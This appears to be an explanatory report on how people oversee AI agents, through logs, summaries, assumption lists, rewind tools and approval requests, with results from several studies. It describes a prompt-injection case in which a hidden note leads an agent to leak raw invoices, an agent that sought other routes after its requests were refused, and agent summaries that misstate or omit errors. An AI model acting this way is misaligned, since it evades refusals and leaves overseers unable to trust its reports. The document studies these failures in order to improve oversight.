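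People can also give input by arranging material instead of making corrections. Virginia Tech's *Visual workspaces as the common ground for Human-AI Sensemaking* describes using a person's visual workspace, such as an arrangement of notes and documents, as common ground with a language model. The researchers report that workspaces made by people can improve the model's performance, and they have used such workspaces to steer its summaries. This could help people convey knowledge that is hard to put into an instruction, such as a sense that two reports belong together. Even if the summaries improve, the person might not notice a bad one.

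None of these studies tests the case of the three insurance answers, where a person has to correct an assumption that has already spread. Conklin and North plan to test this, but they report no results yet, and their prototype so far supports only viewing and navigation. Participants in the planned study will revise an early assumption that later answers or summaries have reused. The researchers will measure whether people identify the affected conclusions, whether the deleted content returns and whether unrelated requirements survive. The comparison group will have the same model and similar editing tools, but no links between exchanges and no edit history. Conklin and North say that if the links make almost no difference, that would count against their design even if people preferred it.

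## Following an agent through a long task

A shared plan settles what an agent should do, but the agent still makes many choices while it works, often with nobody watching. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave five cooperating agents a question about one baseball player's statistics from 1977. The agents exchanged 71 messages, totaling 6,368 words, and got the answer wrong. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 27 minutes. An agent that works for hours could produce several hundred messages, and 300 of the same average length would take nearly two hours to read. A supervisor with ten minutes has to rely on a selection from the record.

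### What current products show

Most products for supervising agents combine some of the following:

| Part of the display | What the supervisor sees | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Steps planned, under way and finished | How well the agent carried out each step |
| Action log | Each search, click, command or file change | Choices the agent made by not acting |
| Screenshots and recordings | The pages and programs the agent used | Sources the agent never opened |
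| Summary | A short account of a group of steps | Mistakes within a step |
| Approval request | The next action | How earlier steps affect that action |
| Finished product with evidence | The result, with tests, sources or recordings | Checks the agent didn't run |

Google's programming tool Antigravity is organised around documents that the agent produces as it works. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent writes a plan and a task list before coding, shows the changes to the code as it makes them, and finishes with a walkthrough of what it did. Users can comment on each document, much as they would in a shared document. Google argues that scrolling through raw actions is tedious and that these documents let people verify the agent's logic "at a glance". But the agent writes the walkthrough itself, so the walkthrough will probably omit any mistake the agent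 hasn't noticed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Auto mode, now the default on most plans, replaces most of these requests with an automated review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users choose between approving one action and granting permission for a whole session.

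### Three studies of one agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well such records help people find mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. The display listed the plan, described every action, summarised groups of actions and stored screenshots. Participants could intervene or try again, but among completed attempts, the result was still wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

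Most of these mistakes were small. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In the faulty pizza order, the cart contained two items, but the participant read in the log that the agent had added three and believed it.

Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, and eight of the 12 said they would rather leave the agent running and come back later. The second study therefore tested three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" with a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the agent's assumptions. The full log was always available.

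| | Flowchart | Linked text | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. People's written reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows sensible steps without showing whether the agent carried them out properly.

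For the last study, the researchers attached the specification to the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary log. In each set, two of the four runs ended in a wrong answer. The paper reports accuracy as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from its other averages.

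| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

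People caught the same number of errors with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the log.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led them to check again. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident.

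These estimates are all rough because the study had only 12 participants. The differences, in standard deviations with 95% intervals, were 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) for accuracy, −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) for the time taken to catch an error, and 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) for confidence in missed errors. Only the last interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

The checklist may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

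### One run in three displays

The aquarium task shows why a complete log can still hide a mistake. Suppose a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old plans four visits in a year and asks how much annual passes would save. The toddler gets in free. The family lives in Seattle, and residents of Washington State can tick a box on the ticket page to get lower prices. The agent leaves the box empty, as Magentic-UI consistently did. With invented prices, the entries that matter in a 60-entry log might be:

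| Entry | Action |
|---|---|
| 12 | Open the aquarium's ticket page |
| 17 | Read adult ticket: $40 |
| 23 | Look for child ticket: not found |
| 24 | Use $30 as a typical child price |
| 38 | Read annual passes: $120 per adult, $80 per child |
| 52 | 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − (120 + 120 + 80) = 120 |

The agent answers that passes save $120. If a child's ticket really costs $25, the saving is $100, so the guess did little harm. But if residents pay $30 per adult and $15 per child, four visits cost $300, which is $20 less than the $320 total for the passes.

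| Display | The guessed child price | The non-resident prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Entry 24 of 60 | No entry, but a screenshot shows the empty box |
| Summary: "Compared four visits with annual passes, using official prices" | Missing | Missing |
| Assumptions list | "Child ticket estimated at $30" | "Family does not live in Washington State" |

A careful reader of the log would find the less important mistake but miss the one that reverses the advice, because the log records actions and the agent took no action on the box. The summary is incomplete, and its phrase "official prices" is falsely reassuring because it is wrong for the child's ticket. The question of residency appears in words only in the assumptions list, and the family can answer it there without opening any screenshots.

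In the first study, only two of the 12 participants noticed the residency assumption. One noticed it because of a question from Magentic-UI, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The list works only if its author recognises that leaving a box empty is an assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists by hand, and an automatically generated list would miss some assumptions. Participants in their last study also caught no more errors, but the tasks had fixed answers that didn't depend on the participant's circumstances. Participants expected assumptions to be more useful in daily life than in the study. That seems plausible, since a parent knows where the family lives, but nobody has tested it with people checking their own tasks.

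### Looking things up faster

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for people who run several agents at once. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of how long each took, the files it produced and a more technical log. They can also interrupt an agent with a message or change its task.

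Eight people used AgentGUI to answer questions about one finished run and an existing dashboard to answer questions about another. Each run had 14 or 15 questions, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had made. People averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the existing dashboard (p = 0.023), a difference of about 13 minutes over all the questions for a run. They also answered more questions correctly with AgentGUI, 93% compared with 80%, although one session with a score of 50% lowered the existing dashboard's average.

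A study this small can establish a large difference in speed if nearly everyone is faster, and here the difference was large. But participants knew what to look for, and they could tell from the quiz where to find the relevant information. Someone supervising the aquarium run wouldn't be given a question like "Did the agent tick the residents' box?" Faster lookup helps once a supervisor suspects something, and it leaves more time for checking. The study doesn't show that people would become suspicious sooner, or that they would intervene at the right moment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test people steering an agent live.

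One study tested an automated manager, a language model that compares an agent's work with its task and sends the work back if something is missing. After one such audit, the share of tasks one small model completed rose from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, so this result doesn't show that their contents were correct.

### Rewinding an agent

Epperson and colleagues' AGDebugger lets users who find a mistake partway through a run try a fix without starting over. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so a user can return to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The original run remains beside the new one as a separate column of coloured blocks, showing where the two diverge.

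In the first part of AGDebugger's evaluation, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that couldn't rewind. They described the errors equally well with both. With the full tool, they spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried any edits.

In the second part, the researchers gave eight other people a list of the known errors and half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. Of the participants' 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, such as by telling an agent to sort a table before reading the first row. They rated the ability to rewind 4.9 out of 5, even though most of them did not get a correct result.

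Participants struggled partly because they didn't know what the agents could do. Some told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites, but it could carry out only one step per instruction. It was also hard to tell whether an edit had worked, because a language model can respond differently each time and may give more weight to older messages than to the edited one. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. Today's agents are much more capable, so the success rate is out of date, but a changed outcome can still be due to chance, and users need to repeat the run to check.

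Rewinding an agent, like editing its context, can't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. Epperson and colleagues conclude that irreversible actions need checks before they happen.

### Oversight as people practise it

Experienced users often don't watch their agents work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely monitored an agent during a run, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it midway.

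Reviewing the result was hard too. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well, and each correction could change other parts that they then had to read again. They coped by relying on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the agent probably followed it.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the output and the agent's explanations will reveal serious problems.
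- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That is fair, but some of the rules are better than others. Tests check the code itself, and one developer said people could stop reading the code if they could guarantee good tests. Judging a run by its plan is much riskier, since "the process looked reasonable" was the usual excuse for missed errors in the Magentic-UI studies. The last rule reduces checking where the person is least able to notice a mistake.

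The 17 developers interviewed in mid-2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, gave their agents fairly small tasks. Skipping live monitoring makes sense for a two-minute task but is harder to justify for a run of several hours, in which an early mistake can waste the rest of the work.

People can also spend their time on the wrong kind of checking. In the AI grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one participant said it was tempting to regrade every answer because the layout looked like the exams they used to grade, so they fell back into old habits. The 12 participants then designed their own screens in four groups. Two groups left out the "accept" button beside each answer because the button invites people to judge every case. All four added ways to sort or group the answers, so that a supervisor could start with unusual ones or with students whom the AI had only just failed.

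How a supervisor chooses which answers to check affects how many errors they find. If the AI misgrades four of 82 answers and the supervisor has time to read 20, reading 20 at random will find about one of the four on average. One participant proposed starting with the answers the AI was least confident about, which would find more if its confidence is well calibrated. The workshops produced designs but didn't test whether any of them helped people find more errors.

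### What people approve

With approval requests, a supervisor doesn't have to keep watching the agent and is involved only when it is about to act. This can fail because people stop reading the requests (approval fatigue) or because the requests leave out information they need.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

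According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the requests they see. The company takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Experiments that include harmful requests are more informative.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a short simulation of one day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of participants decided on every action. For a second group, a language model allowed actions that looked harmless and referred the rest to the participant. A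 third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on requests and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even people who decided on every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. They may have wanted some of these actions, since 88% of this group approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of out-of-scope actions.

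Standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, though Yan didn't test this explanation. Late in recruitment, all new participants went into the standing-rules group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomized one.

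Fatigue probably doesn't explain much of this, because sessions averaged only about 11 minutes. The automated review also passed all seven out-of-scope actions on to the user. People saw eight fewer requests than those who approved everything, but they didn't block more actions. Reducing the number of requests therefore isn't enough if people can't tell which ones to refuse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) changed what the permission request contained. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both acceptable, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

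Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the request, made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
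| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. It didn't label this a violation, so people still had to check the action against the instructions. Most of the improvement over the short description came from adding information. Linking the facts brought a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this may not be real, since the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful actions whether they saw the log or the linked statement.

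These statements were also correct, which a working product can't guarantee. In a separate test, the program that traces where files come from detected 89.2% of violations. A person who trusted its statements might overlook the violations it missed.

### When to interrupt

A better request takes longer to read, so an agent can't use it for everything. The number of harmful actions that a supervisor stops is roughly

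$$\text{harmful actions stopped} = H \times s \times r$$

where *H* is the number of harmful actions, *s* is the share of them that the agent submits for approval and *r* is the share of those that the supervisor refuses. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, three of them harmful. If it asks about all 300 with a short description, the refusal rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues implies 3 × 1 × 0.45 = 1.35 stopped, after 81 minutes of decisions. If it selects 20 actions, catches 89% of the harmful ones and explains their consequences, the supervisor stops 3 × 0.89 × 0.76 = 2.03 in 11 minutes.

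The calculation favors the first method because it assumes that people are as careful at the three-hundredth request as in a short experiment. It also makes both methods look better than they would in ordinary use, since half of the requests in the experiment were harmful and people had reason to stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for fatigue by treating attention as a limited budget. In its model, human review can end up worse when a guard asks about everything than when it asks five times. That result comes from the model, not from tests with people.

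An interruption is most justified before an action that nobody can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from an action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation when recovery is difficult. It also reports that one agent kept looking for other routes after a developer refused several requests. A refusal should therefore apply to the outcome, such as sharing the raw invoices, and not only to one command.

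It is harder to select which of the user's open decisions to raise. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked being asked clarifying questions, and two wanted them all in a single interruption. But asking about every small choice would recreate the original problem. An agent could ask about residency before it compares prices, and put the choice of a Saturday on the assumptions list for later.

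In a study by Anthropic, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form instead of disappearing. That may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

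Organisations can monitor whether reviewers are still checking an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and letting only people who don't benefit from an approval give it.

The obvious time to interrupt the insurance agent is just before it pays. If it asked only "Buy this policy for £540?", the driver would probably say yes quickly. A program that compares the purchase with the driver's instructions would find no violation, because the driver never mentioned commuting. But if the request also included "This policy does not cover driving to work", the driver could refuse the purchase without opening the log.
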